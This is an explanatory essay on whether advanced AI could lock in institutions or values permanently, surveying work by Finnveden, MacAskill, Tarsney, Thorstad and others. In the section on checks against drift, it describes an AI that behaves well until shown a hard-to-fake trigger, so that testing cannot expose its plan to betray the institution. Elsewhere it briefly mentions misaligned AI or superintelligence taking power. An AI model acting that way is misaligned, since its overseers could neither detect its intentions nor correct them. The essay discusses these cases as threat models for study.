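A free society in which machines do all the work would be an attractor only if attempts to overturn it usually failed and left its institutions able to resist the next one. Anyone claiming that such a society could survive would first have to define it, for example as one where voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it. They would then have to explain what happens when a president cancels an election. Today some officials would resign, some soldiers would refuse orders and some companies would stop paying tax. If machines did those jobs, the outcome would depend on what the machines did, who had chosen their instructions and whether the president could change them.

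The society would also have to withstand gradual pressure, such as a steady fall in the share of income that comes from work, and changes too fast for its courts to follow. Competitors who ignore its rules should be unable to grow at its expense, which is the problem Carlsmith raises. A society that recovers from each shock separately may collapse if two happen together, so it would help to know how much it could survive at once.

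Researchers could test parts of this by letting AI agents run a simulated country and checking whether its institutions recover when one agent seizes power. They could also study towns and agencies that already depend heavily on automation. Neither test would be conclusive, because simulated citizens might behave unlike real ones and a town can call on the national government for help. But before a country relies on a proposed safeguard, either test could show that it fails.

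## Could advanced AI make one outcome permanent?

A society can recover from every shock for centuries and still end. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would let people build institutions that could preserve something, such as a religion, democratic government or a ban on certain weapons, for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

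### Five views of the long-run future

Finnveden and colleagues contrast their view with four others. The first is that humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years. The second is that Darwinian competition will turn intelligent life into whatever reproduces best. The third is that moral reflection will lead every civilisation to the same goal, such as the happiness of all creatures. If any of these three is right, the outcome is more or less settled already. The fourth is that the outcome will never be settled, because nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose over the next thousand years.

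Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defend a fifth view. They think people could stabilise many features of society in many different forms, so most of the future may depend on what happens early. This is a claim about what is possible, and it could be true even if society is very likely to destroy itself before it settles into a lasting form.

### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

By their definition, lock-in happens when the long-run form of some feature of society goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. Uncertainty here means what would be uncertain to an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still can't predict chance events such as the weather. If a secret treaty had already decided who would govern Mars, the public's ignorance of the treaty would not count as uncertainty in this sense.

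The philosopher Toby Ord earlier defined lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. It is hard to specify for whom change must be almost impossible, since a dictator might be able to abolish her own regime tomorrow and yet be certain never to do so.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in the best he knows, but he prefers not to rely on the term. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, which excludes a dictator who could leave it but doesn't want to. The definition also has no sharp boundary, because "notably" and "much less" are matters of degree. He instead uses "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for much of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change its expected value.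 For example, if either the United States or China became dominant after superintelligence, the winner might change its form of government many times. No single state of society would last, but the future might still go better or worse because of who won. A rule that everyone drives on the left wouldn't qualify even if it lasted a million years, because it makes the future no better or worse.

*Here Are The Pathways*, an essay from the group Formation Research, keeps the term "lock-in" because it is short and memorable, but accepts that MacAskill's term may be more precise.

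### Storing values and acting on them

People have always passed on their values imperfectly. The people who wrote the Bible left a text, but nobody can ask them what they think of embryo research. An AGI could answer such questions on behalf of an institution's founders, after spending years discussing difficult cases with them while they were alive. If scientists learned to copy a human brain in software, copies of the founders could answer the questions themselves.

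Computers can also keep such a mind unchanged for a very long time. Suppose a computer holds three copies of every digit, each copy has a 1 per cent chance of changing during a year, and the computer resets all three to the majority value at the end of each year. For any given digit, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 years. With eleven copies, it will be wrong less than once in two billion years. This assumes that the errors are independent. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would need to keep copies in many places. Finnveden and colleagues reasonably consider this part of their argument solid.

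Carrying out the founders' wishes is more difficult. Today every institution relies on people who also want other things, such as money or status. With AGI, machines could do all the work an institution needs to survive, but this assumes a solution to alignment, which nobody has yet. Finnveden and colleagues think a solution is likely with enough time and effort, partly because lock-in requires solving only an easy version of the problem. The AI would need only human-level ability, and its values could differ slightly from the founders'. Checking it could also be slow and expensive, since a dominant institution could ban any cheaper competing AI.

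The institution would gain that last advantage only after it became dominant. Until then, it would be competing with groups whose AI was cheaper and less carefully tested, and it might have to test its own AI less carefully too. If alignment fails altogether, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world, which might also be permanent.

### Checks against drift

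An AI has to learn in order to act, and learning could change its goals. Engineers might find a way to store those goals separately from everything else it knows. But people's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if the same is true of AGI, new experiences could shift its values. The concepts in a goal can change too. An AI ordered to protect all citizens will eventually have to decide whether a software copy of a citizen counts as a citizen.

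Finnveden and colleagues describe several checks the institution could use. In hard cases, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI and ask that copy to decide. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A fresh copy would need to learn how the world had changed, and what it learned might sway it. The institution could therefore brief several copies differently and let them argue. For routine work, it could reset each AI often. For long projects, it could appoint supervisors that had seen less of the material and were less likely to have changed.

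It could also put decisions to a vote among copies of the program. If 101 copies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of drifting, the chance that most of them would drift is less than one in a billion billion. But copies of one program are likely to share its weaknesses, so a bad argument that persuades one of them may persuade them all, and they would then vote unanimously for the wrong decision.

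Tests could also miss an AI that wanted to betray the institution, because it could wait for a signal that its testers were unable to fake. For example, the signal could be the two prime numbers that multiply to give an enormous number, which are extremely hard to find but easy to check. If the AI behaved well until someone showed it those primes, no test would expose it. The institution would have to read the AI's intentions from its internal workings, which Finnveden and colleagues think would probably become possible for an institution willing to pay for it.

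If all this failed, the institution could keep its AIs away from whatever changed them. It could forbid some kinds of philosophy or, at the extreme, stop all technological and social change so that no new kind of case arose. With these options, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift, though they admit they can't rule out every source of it. They add that resetting and testing minds in this way could be a moral catastrophe if the AIs have interests of their own, though that might not stop a ruthless founder.

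### Defence against disruption

The institution would also have to survive external threats, including natural disasters. Ord estimates the risk that natural disasters will destroy humanity or permanently ruin civilisation at about one in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed constant, a civilisation as vulnerable as ours would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. An AI civilisation should have a better chance, because it would not catch diseases and could run on nuclear power while dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sun.

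People and other AIs are the greater danger to the institution. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. It could then make as many loyal AIs as it needed and have them watch everyone else. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power at least roughly comparable to a human brain's. At that price, one AI watcher for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the output of the world economy. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be 7 per cent of that output. The institution probably wouldn't need to watch everybody. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into space.

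This defence has two gaps. A watcher may not understand what a much cleverer AI is doing, so the institution would have to own the best AI or ban anything better. A world run from one centre might also have a flaw that a single hacker could exploit everywhere at once. Finnveden and colleagues name this as their main uncertainty about how much control would be enough. Alien civilisations could also be stronger than the institution, but the models they cite suggest we won't meet any for billions of years.

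Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could stop all progress and still last that long.

### Would anyone do it?

The argument so far shows at most that permanent institutions are feasible. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would want to create one they couldn't later change. Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier defended a similar idea on his blog Cold Takes, called his own case for it "pretty hand-wavy".

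If society has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of entering a permanent state, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a thousand years and is almost certain to within ten thousand, provided the state is permanent or at least far easier to enter than to leave. Fear could give leaders a more immediate reason to attempt lock-in. If AGI compressed a century of inventions and wars into a few years, leaders who only wanted to survive might build much stronger institutions than any we have now, and it might then take little extra effort to make them last longer.

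Some attempts at lock-in might be welcome. For example, AGI could make it much harder for a would-be dictator to overturn a constitution that protects basic rights against everything except a free vote.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) judges lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction, but doesn't estimate the probability of either. It defines lock-in as entering a state, or the basin of attraction of a state, that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave.

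### What has ended regimes in the past

Every past attempt at permanent rule has failed or is too recent to judge. Finnveden and colleagues discuss four causes of failure and argue that AGI could weaken each.

| Cause of change | Example | What could remove it | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A world government or a single dominant power | Rivals agree or lose |
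| Ageing and death | Successors changed the course of communist rule in the Soviet Union and China | Leaders who don't age, or AI in their place | Medicine stops ageing, or alignment works |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A lead too large for any invention to overturn | One group is already dominant |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | AI soldiers and police | Alignment works |

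Aging may do little to limit how long dictators rule. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways first, so immortality would help them mainly once those other threats were gone.

MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The regime would then have had no succession problem. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a person could come into conflict, since each would want its own happiness.

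Designing successors would avoid this difficulty. MacAskill argues that most future minds will probably be AIs, and that their makers will choose what these AIs want. A ruler could fill a country with beings who sincerely admired him, so he would not need to spy on them. The same power could make a society's values permanent even without a dictator. If moral progress happens partly because children disagree with their parents, parents who could choose their children's opinions might end it while meaning well.

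People might also learn to alter their own minds precisely. A believer could make her faith immune to evidence and ensure that she would never want to undo the change. This would matter most if she also held power and lived for a very long time.

Other developments would remove sources of disruption. MacAskill describes a point of technological maturity, when people would have made all the major inventions, so no new one could upset the balance of power. If power became concentrated in one country or person, competition between states would no longer force change. He thinks a dictator would be especially bad for the long run, because people who seek such power tend to be crueller than average and nobody could make them listen to criticism.

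Power could also stay divided permanently if defending were easier than attacking. No such advantage has lasted on Earth, where cannon eventually made castles obsolete, but one might last in space. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that an attacker would have to cross enormous distances and hit targets from light-years away, while defenders could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Whoever first settled a star system could then keep it indefinitely, so the division could become permanent without a dictator. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies, so the division of space might begin soon after AGI. This is the most speculative of his mechanisms, because nobody has experience of interstellar war.

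### How much of the future will this century decide?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, which gives a variance of 2,500. If events this century moved the chances to 79 per cent for one outcome and 21 per cent for the other, the variance would fall by a third, to about 1,660. His estimate is also consistent with a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing, because the average drop would be the same.

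He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. He doesn't calculate the figure, so it is best read as his personal judgement. It rests on several beliefs. He cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI, on one definition, by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI would lead to explosive technological and industrial growth, and expects such growth to leave one country or alliance far ahead of the rest. He also thinks that people who can entrench themselves usually try, as Stalin and Elizabeth I did. This historical claim is the best supported. The step from wanting power to keeping it for ever is much weaker, because everyone on his list has either died or still faces the usual risks of death and losing power.

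### How a short hold on power could become permanent

Rulers may not need a permanent institution from the start. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can count on only ten years in power. They use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. He suggests that the American founders may have reached this velocity, if their constitution ends up shaping the values of the first AGI-run institutions.

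Whether a ruler can stay in power forever depends on how quickly the risk of losing power shrinks. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in every period after that. The chance of never losing power is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 and so on, or about 81 per cent. If the risk stays at 10 per cent in every period, the ruler is certain to lose power eventually.

| Periods survived | Danger stays at 10% | Danger falls to 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… | Danger halves each period |
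|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 59% | 81% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 24% | 81% |
| For ever | 0 | 0 | 81% |

A regime has some chance of lasting for ever only if the dangers of all periods add up to a finite number. If the danger halves each period, the total is 20 per cent. In the middle column the danger also shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that the total grows without limit. The regime is therefore certain to fall eventually, though it has a good chance of lasting for a very long time first.

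A regime that never escapes the risk of ending can still last long enough to do great harm. Suppose its periods last 10, 20, 40 years and so on, as in MacAskill's example, and it has a 10 per cent chance of ending in each. It then has a 48 per cent chance of surviving the first seven periods, which total 1,270 years.

The sum doesn't show whether the danger would keep halving. A ruler might remove the obvious threats first and be left with those that are hard to see, such as a fault in the machines that protect him. If even a 0.1 per cent danger remained in every period, the regime would eventually fall. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on something like the checks that Finnveden and colleagues describe, and those checks would have to keep improving.

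Good arrangements could grow in the same way. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that a one-month pause in AI development could give leaders enough time to see that they needed another month.

### Could opinion narrow without anyone intending it?

A society might also become stuck because its members come to think alike. Language models learn from what people write, and people learn from the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop could entrench false beliefs, and looks for signs of it in real conversations.

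In one mathematical model, a group of people and one AI all try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the height of a mountain. Everyone keeps taking measurements, which contain random errors. The AI combines the people's estimates with its own and reports the result, and the people adjust their estimates towards it. They mistakenly treat the AI's report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. So they count their own opinions twice, then pass the result back to the AI.

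The result depends on whether (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, where N counts the people and the AI, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI. With 100 people and both weights at 0.08, the product is 0.64, so each trip round the loop returns 64 per cent of the earlier confidence. The returned confidence shrinks with each trip, and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. With both weights at 0.12, the product is 1.44, and the returned confidence grows to about 38 times its starting strength after ten trips. New measurements then hardly count, and the group becomes ever more certain of an estimate that depends mostly on its earliest evidence.

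This is a true threshold, but the theorem implies only that the final estimate will not be exactly right. If a hundred people's initial errors were independent, their average could still be close to the truth. The result is more worrying if they began with a shared prejudice. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a large group, so adding users doesn't automatically push a society past the threshold.

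They then ran a simulation with 100 agents and one "authority", all played by the small language model GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held opinions taken from an online debating forum, for example on whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round the authority summarised all their opinions, and the agents consulted it and revised their views. On all four topics the group ended near one extreme. In a debate about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average opinion moved from near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 to around 0.9. But the agents had instructions to treat the authority as an expert and received no new evidence, so some convergence was almost guaranteed. The move to the extremes is more surprising, though it might be specific to this model.

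The real data came from WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts that came up and focused on those about morality, politics or religion. They measured diversity by how closely related two randomly chosen concepts were. If new models trained on recent conversations narrow what people talk about, the trend in diversity should turn downwards when a new version replaces an old one.

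On their main measure it did so at all three replacements they could study. Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, diversity on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users and allowed for differences between them, new versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

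This is weak evidence for lock-in. It covers only three dates, and anything else that changed around them could have caused the turn. People who ask a chatbot about fewer subjects haven't necessarily changed their opinions, and they may hear many other opinions at work or at home. The data also don't show that the loss would be hard to reverse. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and propose randomised experiments, such as using a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers for only some users. They also mention forces that work against the loop, such as fact-checking and AI that learns from sources other than people.

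### Rulers err, rivals appear and learning systems drift

MacAskill expects superintelligent advisers to save rulers from many of the mistakes that ended earlier regimes. But the institution would preserve a mistake in its founding rules as carefully as everything else. Suppose the founders require every law to have the consent of most citizens, and later grant citizenship to AIs. Whoever could copy an AI a billion times would then control the law. Errors like this are a good reason to doubt that founders would get the future they wanted, but a weaker reason to doubt that the outcome would be permanent, since the result of a mistake could also last.

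Rivals are a more serious problem. In their defence of the institution, Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has no equals, but the struggle to reach that position could fail or destroy what the founders hoped to preserve. Countries might instead agree on a compromise treaty and build AIs to enforce it. Each country would need to verify that the others' AIs were loyal to the treaty, which MacAskill thinks future tools for reading an AI's goals could make possible in principle.

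The danger from rivals also limits what an institution can do about drift. The surest protection is to stop learning and inventing, but a country that did this while others carried on would soon be too weak to defend itself against them. Only an institution without rivals could do it safely. So the case for permanence is strongest for a stagnant world government and much weaker for a group of competing powers, each of which has to keep changing to survive. Even the stagnant government could not last forever if it stopped progress before it could leave Earth, because the sun will make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years.

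## Would different paths lead to the same place in the end?

Even if advanced AI made very durable institutions possible, early choices might not affect the distant future. Later shocks could erase the effects of good and bad choices alike, or every path could eventually lead to the same outcome. In both cases, steering AI would still matter for the next few decades or centuries, but not for the long run.

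### Why lasting states might preserve an effect

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that effects on the far future usually matter most when we compare our options. They regard the washing-out hypothesis, the idea that effects fade with time, as the most serious objection to their view.

Greaves and MacAskill treat history as a path through all the states the world could be in. They first defined an attractor state as a set of these states in which the world, once it enters, tends to remain for an extremely long time. The later version of *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) instead uses the term "persistent state" and requires the expected stay to be extremely long. The newer term suits their argument better because the argument depends only on the state lasting, whereas an attractor state in the usual sense also has to draw the system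 back after a disturbance.

Suppose the world may soon settle into one of two persistent states, one better than the other, and someone can change the odds. The effect of their action will last as long as the state does. Greaves and MacAskill therefore need to know only that both states would last and which would be better on average, and they don't need a detailed forecast of the far future. Similarly, a doctor who saves a newborn doesn't need to predict what job the child will have at forty.

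Their clearest example is extinction, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. The 2019 version of the paper also discusses severe climate change, a world government and AI that outlives its makers. The 2021 version focuses on extinction and on two dangers from superintelligence, which could seize power for itself or keep an authoritarian ruler's ideology in force indefinitely.

The argument still depends on the chance that a change will last, which nobody has measured. Greaves and MacAskill imagine that a world government has a 1 per cent chance of forming within a century. A billion dollars of well-chosen grants would make life under it 0.1 per cent better, with a 0.1 per cent chance that the improvement lasted until the end of civilisation. If a quadrillion people are still to live, $10,000 of this money would do as much good as saving 100 lives, whereas the same sum spent on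 malaria prevention would save about three. But if the chance of lasting were 0.001 per cent, the $10,000 in grants would do only as much good as saving one life, and malaria prevention would be better.

### How fast could later events erase an effect?

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), models how the effects of an action can disappear. Suppose campaigners persuade a country to let its citizens overrule decisions by AI officials. A coup might later abolish the rule. Or, if the campaign had failed, a later government might have introduced the rule anyway. Either event would end the difference the campaign made. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes they arrive at a constant rate, r, so the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

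If an effect has a constant 1 per cent a year rate of ending, the probability that it survives 1,000 years is e^(−10), or about 0.005 per cent. At 0.01 per cent a year, the probability is e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent.

| Rate r per year | Average time until an event | Effect survives 1,000 years | Effect survives 10,000 years | Effect survives a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 years | 0.005% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
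| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million years | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

Tarsney starts the clock 1,000 years from now, so an action must first make a difference that lasts until then.

He uses the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. He assumes that the best public-health programmes would give about 333 people 30 more years of healthy life each, or 10,000 years in total. The alternative is to reduce the risk that humanity dies out within 1,000 years. He deliberately makes this option look weak by assuming that even if everyone worked on nothing else for the whole period, the chance of survival would rise by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, which raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion.

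If people stay on Earth and enjoy 6 billion years of healthy life every year, this donation is worth 0.00012 of a healthy year for each year its effect lasts. To match the public-health programmes, the effect would have to last about 83 million years on average, so Tarsney's conclusion changes at r = 0.000000012. Under more favourable assumptions, with the money 5,000 times as effective and Earth supporting 100 times as much well-being, the effect would need to last only about 170 years on average, and the conclusion changes at r = 0.006.

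Space settlement also makes a large difference. If it begins in 1,000 years, the conclusion changes at r = 0.000135, even on the original pessimistic view of what the money can do. At that value of r, an effect lasts about 7,400 years on average. Settlers spreading at a tenth of the speed of light would reach about 90,000 stars in 10,000 years and eight times as many in 20,000, so an effect that lasts twice as long can do far more than twice as much good. Tarsney thinks 0.000135 is towards the high end of plausible values for r, but he considers higher values possible.

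Tarsney argues that uncertainty about r strengthens the case for protecting humanity's survival. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that people settle space and, if they do, one in a thousand that r is a millionth or less. On average, the donation would still do about 47 times as much good as the public-health programmes. But nearly all of that good depends on a one-in-a-million possibility, and the donation is very unlikely to make a difference. Tarsney worries that anyone who always follows such averages will give up likely benefits for tiny chances of enormous ones. The probabilities are also hard to agree on. One reviewer of his paper suggested that some of his more ambitious scenarios about space might deserve a probability as low as 10^(−1000), which Tarsney considers overconfident.

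He expects r to be higher for changes to institutions and values than for extinction, because people can more easily undo such changes or make them later. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could preserve institutions for millions of years, which implies that r could become very low. If the danger also kept shrinking, as in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", a model with a constant r would underestimate how long the effect could last.

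### A civilisation could last without staying good

Tarsney adds that a civilisation might persist while switching between good and bad political systems or moral norms. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance each year of turning from good to bad, and the same chance of turning back. If it starts out good, its expected advantage over one that starts out bad halves about every 34 years and has practically vanished after 1,000 years.

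If good and bad years also cancelled out exactly, preserving this civilisation would do no good on average. Tarsney thinks that would be an unlikely coincidence. If the civilisation instead spent 60 per cent of its time in a good state and 40 per cent in an equally bad one, its survival would be worth a fifth as much as if it were always good. That value would be the same whichever state it started in. So moving between good and bad states can leave a reason to protect humanity's survival but remove the long-run reason to choose good institutions early, unless those institutions can stop the movement.

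### Why most choices may have little predictable effect

Some effects are lasting and predictable but unimportant. In a draft of his paper, Tarsney (2019) points out that someone who shines a laser pointer into the sky can be fairly sure that some of its light will still be travelling in a billion years. It is much harder to find an action whose lasting effects are also valuable.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that people rarely face decisions in which predictable long-run benefits outweigh everything they could achieve in the short run. He gives three reasons, which he calls rapid diminution, washing out and option unawareness.

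Rapid diminution means that the probability of a long-run effect falls quickly as the effect gets larger. Suppose a policy has a 10 per cent chance of saving 10 lives in the far future, a 1 per cent chance of saving 100 and a 0.1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. Each possibility adds one expected life, so if the pattern continues, enormous effects could dominate the total. But if the probability falls a hundredfold at each step, the possibilities add 1, 0.1 and 0.01 expected lives, and enormous effects add little to the total. Thorstad thinks most decisions follow the second pattern, because most actions don't have large effects that persist.

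Thorstad uses "washing out" for cases where possible good and bad effects roughly cancel because we have so little evidence about either. Option unawareness means the best action may be one nobody has thought of. Tarsney imagines a book so well written that it persuades the right people to put civilisation on a good path, partly by including mathematical discoveries that prove its author's abilities. Anyone who can type could physically write it, but nobody knows which words to use.

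Thorstad accepts that asteroid surveys may be an exception. Since the 1990s, the US-funded Spaceguard Survey has found about 95 per cent of nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of about $70 million. Using his lowest estimate of how many people will live in future, 10 trillion, he calculates that it cost about $7 per expected life saved. But his own assumptions imply about $42,000. He supposes that such an asteroid hits Earth about once in 6,000 centuries, that an undetected impact has a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity, and that the survey gives warning for one century, so it would save at most about 1,700 expected lives. Short-term charities can save a life for several thousand dollars. With a thousand times as many future people, the survey would cost only $42 per life, so even this example depends heavily on how many people will live in future.

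Greaves and MacAskill agree that many everyday choices have no predictable long-run effect, and their 2021 argument covers only the most important decisions people face today. They could therefore agree with Thorstad about most choices and still disagree about AI. Nobody can calculate what a rule about AI will do over fifty years the way astronomers can calculate where an asteroid will be. Thorstad's case relies partly on how rarely past actions have had large lasting effects. That evidence is less relevant if AGI makes institutions far more durable, though nobody has yet observed this.

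### Would competition lead everyone to the same way of life?

Even if every path leads to the same outcome, early choices can still affect when society gets there. In the equation with two attractor states, a strong enough push leaves only one, and the starting point then affects only how long the system takes to reach it. Greaves and MacAskill point out that arriving a year early could be very valuable if it gave a huge civilisation an extra year at its best. But if the same progress also made the civilisation end a year earlier, it would gain no extra year at its best and would lose one year at roughly today's level.

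Natural selection could produce this kind of convergence, because whatever spreads fastest eventually outnumbers everything else. Suppose, as in the example of the locusts, that one group's wealth grows by 10 per cent a year and everyone else's by 9 per cent. If the faster group starts with a millionth of the total, it will own half after about 1,500 years. If it starts with a billionth, it will take about 750 years longer, which would hardly matter over a million years.

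However, growth this fast would have to stop long before then. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that people could ever affect about 10^22 stars. Growth of 9 per cent a year, starting from the resources of one star, would use up all those stars in about 590 years, even if travel took no time. A group that started with a millionth of the total would by then own about one part in 5,000. Selection therefore makes starting shares irrelevant only if competition continues after everything has an owner.

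Biology offers evidence of both convergence and path dependence. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and kept them in identical conditions. All twelve evolved to grow faster, but after more than 30,000 generations only one had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population and its ancestor (*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli*, 2008). The ability evolved again from some of the population's later samples, but never from the original ancestor. This suggests that earlier mutations in that population had made the ability easier to evolve.

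Other researchers later produced the same ability in *E. coli* within about 100 generations by selecting for it more directly. So history may matter less when selection strongly favours one result. Human societies and AIs differ from bacteria in many ways, but the experiments show that even identical conditions can lead to different outcomes.

Selection also acts on what groups do, which may reveal little about what they value. Greaves and MacAskill note that a ruler who wanted to build the grandest possible temples and one who wanted to do research would both have reason to settle the stars, because both could use more resources. Competition could make them expand in exactly the same way, but once they stopped expanding, one would use a galaxy's resources for temples and the other for laboratories.

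### Would people come to agree about what is good?

Moral reflection might bring people's values together. In *On What Matters* (2011), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that three major ethical traditions lead to the same principles when properly developed. He compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. If he was right, societies that began with different values might eventually agree, provided they kept reflecting on those values and could still change them.

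In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) doubt that different paths would lead to the same place. For convergence to guarantee a very good future, most people with power would have to reach the right moral views and also want to act on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that today's agreement is poor evidence that this would happen. Almost everyone wants health, safety and wealth, partly because these help with almost any goal. If technology could provide all three to everyone, people would have to decide what to do with the rest of their resources, and their deeper disagreements would matter more, just as two people can agree to save money for years before they discover that one wants a farm and the other a yacht.

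Similar values may have spread in the past partly because powerful countries held them. If so, their spread is weak evidence that reflection leads everyone to the same place. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, 2024) compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. It found that values had moved apart worldwide, especially on tolerance and self-expression, while countries close to one another had become more alike. The surveys record what people thought at the time, so they can't show what the same people would think after centuries of careful discussion.

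Philosophers also disagree about whether there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If there are none, people who start with different values may have no reason to end up with the same ones. Their final values could even depend on how they reflect, for example on which arguments they hear first. If there are such facts, superintelligent advisers might help people discover them, but people could still refuse to ask or not care about the answer.

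Parfit noted in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that few people had studied ethics without religious assumptions until recently, so it was too early to say whether people would eventually agree about ethics, as mathematicians do about mathematics. This is a fair reply to the claim that disagreement today proves agreement is impossible, but it doesn't show that agreement is likely, or that it would come before someone made their own values permanent.

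If everyone consulted the same AI, people might soon agree. But they might agree because of how its developer had trained it, and a different developer could have led them to a different view. That outcome would be highly path-dependent, even though everyone agreed.

### Could compromise replace agreement?

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about compromise. People with different values often care most about different things, so they can trade without changing their values. Suppose two groups share 10 nearby star systems and 90 distant ones equally. The first group wants to live near Earth, so it values each nearby system at 10 and each distant one at 1. The second values every system at 1. The first group's share is worth 95 to it, and the second's is worth 50. If the first group trades 25 of its distant systems for the second group's 5 nearby ones, the shares are worth 120 and 70.

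This could make the future much better, even for a small group, if that group had something to trade. But MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise serious obstacles. A single dominant power could ignore everyone else's wishes. Groups could also threaten to do something others hated unless they received a larger share. If they carried out even some of those threats, the harm might cancel out much of the benefit from trade. Some values are also hard to trade over. For example, people who think it wrong to create artificial minds may object to them in any galaxy.

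Compromise could reduce the need for everyone to agree, but early events would still matter because the terms would reflect who held power when the bargaining began. The two groups reach this bargain because each starts with half of the star systems. If the second group had owned 95 of them, the first would have had much less to offer.

### Is extinction a special case?

Whether paths converge affects how much weight extinction deserves compared with other outcomes. Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The rule makes most sense if nearly every future without such a catastrophe would be close to the best possible.

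*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against this two-way division. Values, institutions and the distribution of power could become permanent in forms that were neither terrible nor close to ideal. If groups with different values divided up space, for instance, some regions could be wonderful and others nearly worthless. People could then improve the long-run future by influencing which arrangements lasted, even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same.

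Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival, extinction is worth 0 and the best future is worth 100. If surviving futures are worth 20 on average, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.2 to the expected value. Raising the average worth of surviving futures from 20 to 21 adds 0.8. But if reflection or compromise would bring all surviving civilisations close to 100 anyway, an extra percentage point on the chance of survival adds about 1, and there is little room to make surviving futures better. This calculation doesn't show which change would be easier to make.

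Extinction could also matter less in the long run if another civilisation took humanity's place. Tarsney considers whether another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or one from elsewhere might settle this part of the universe. He thinks it safe to assume that replacements arise at a rate of no more than one per million years. At that maximum rate, the average wait would be a million years, and the chance of no replacement after five million years would be under 1 per cent. If the newcomers did as well as people would have done, a gap of a million years would take up only 0.2 per cent of the 500 million years for which Earth may remain habitable.

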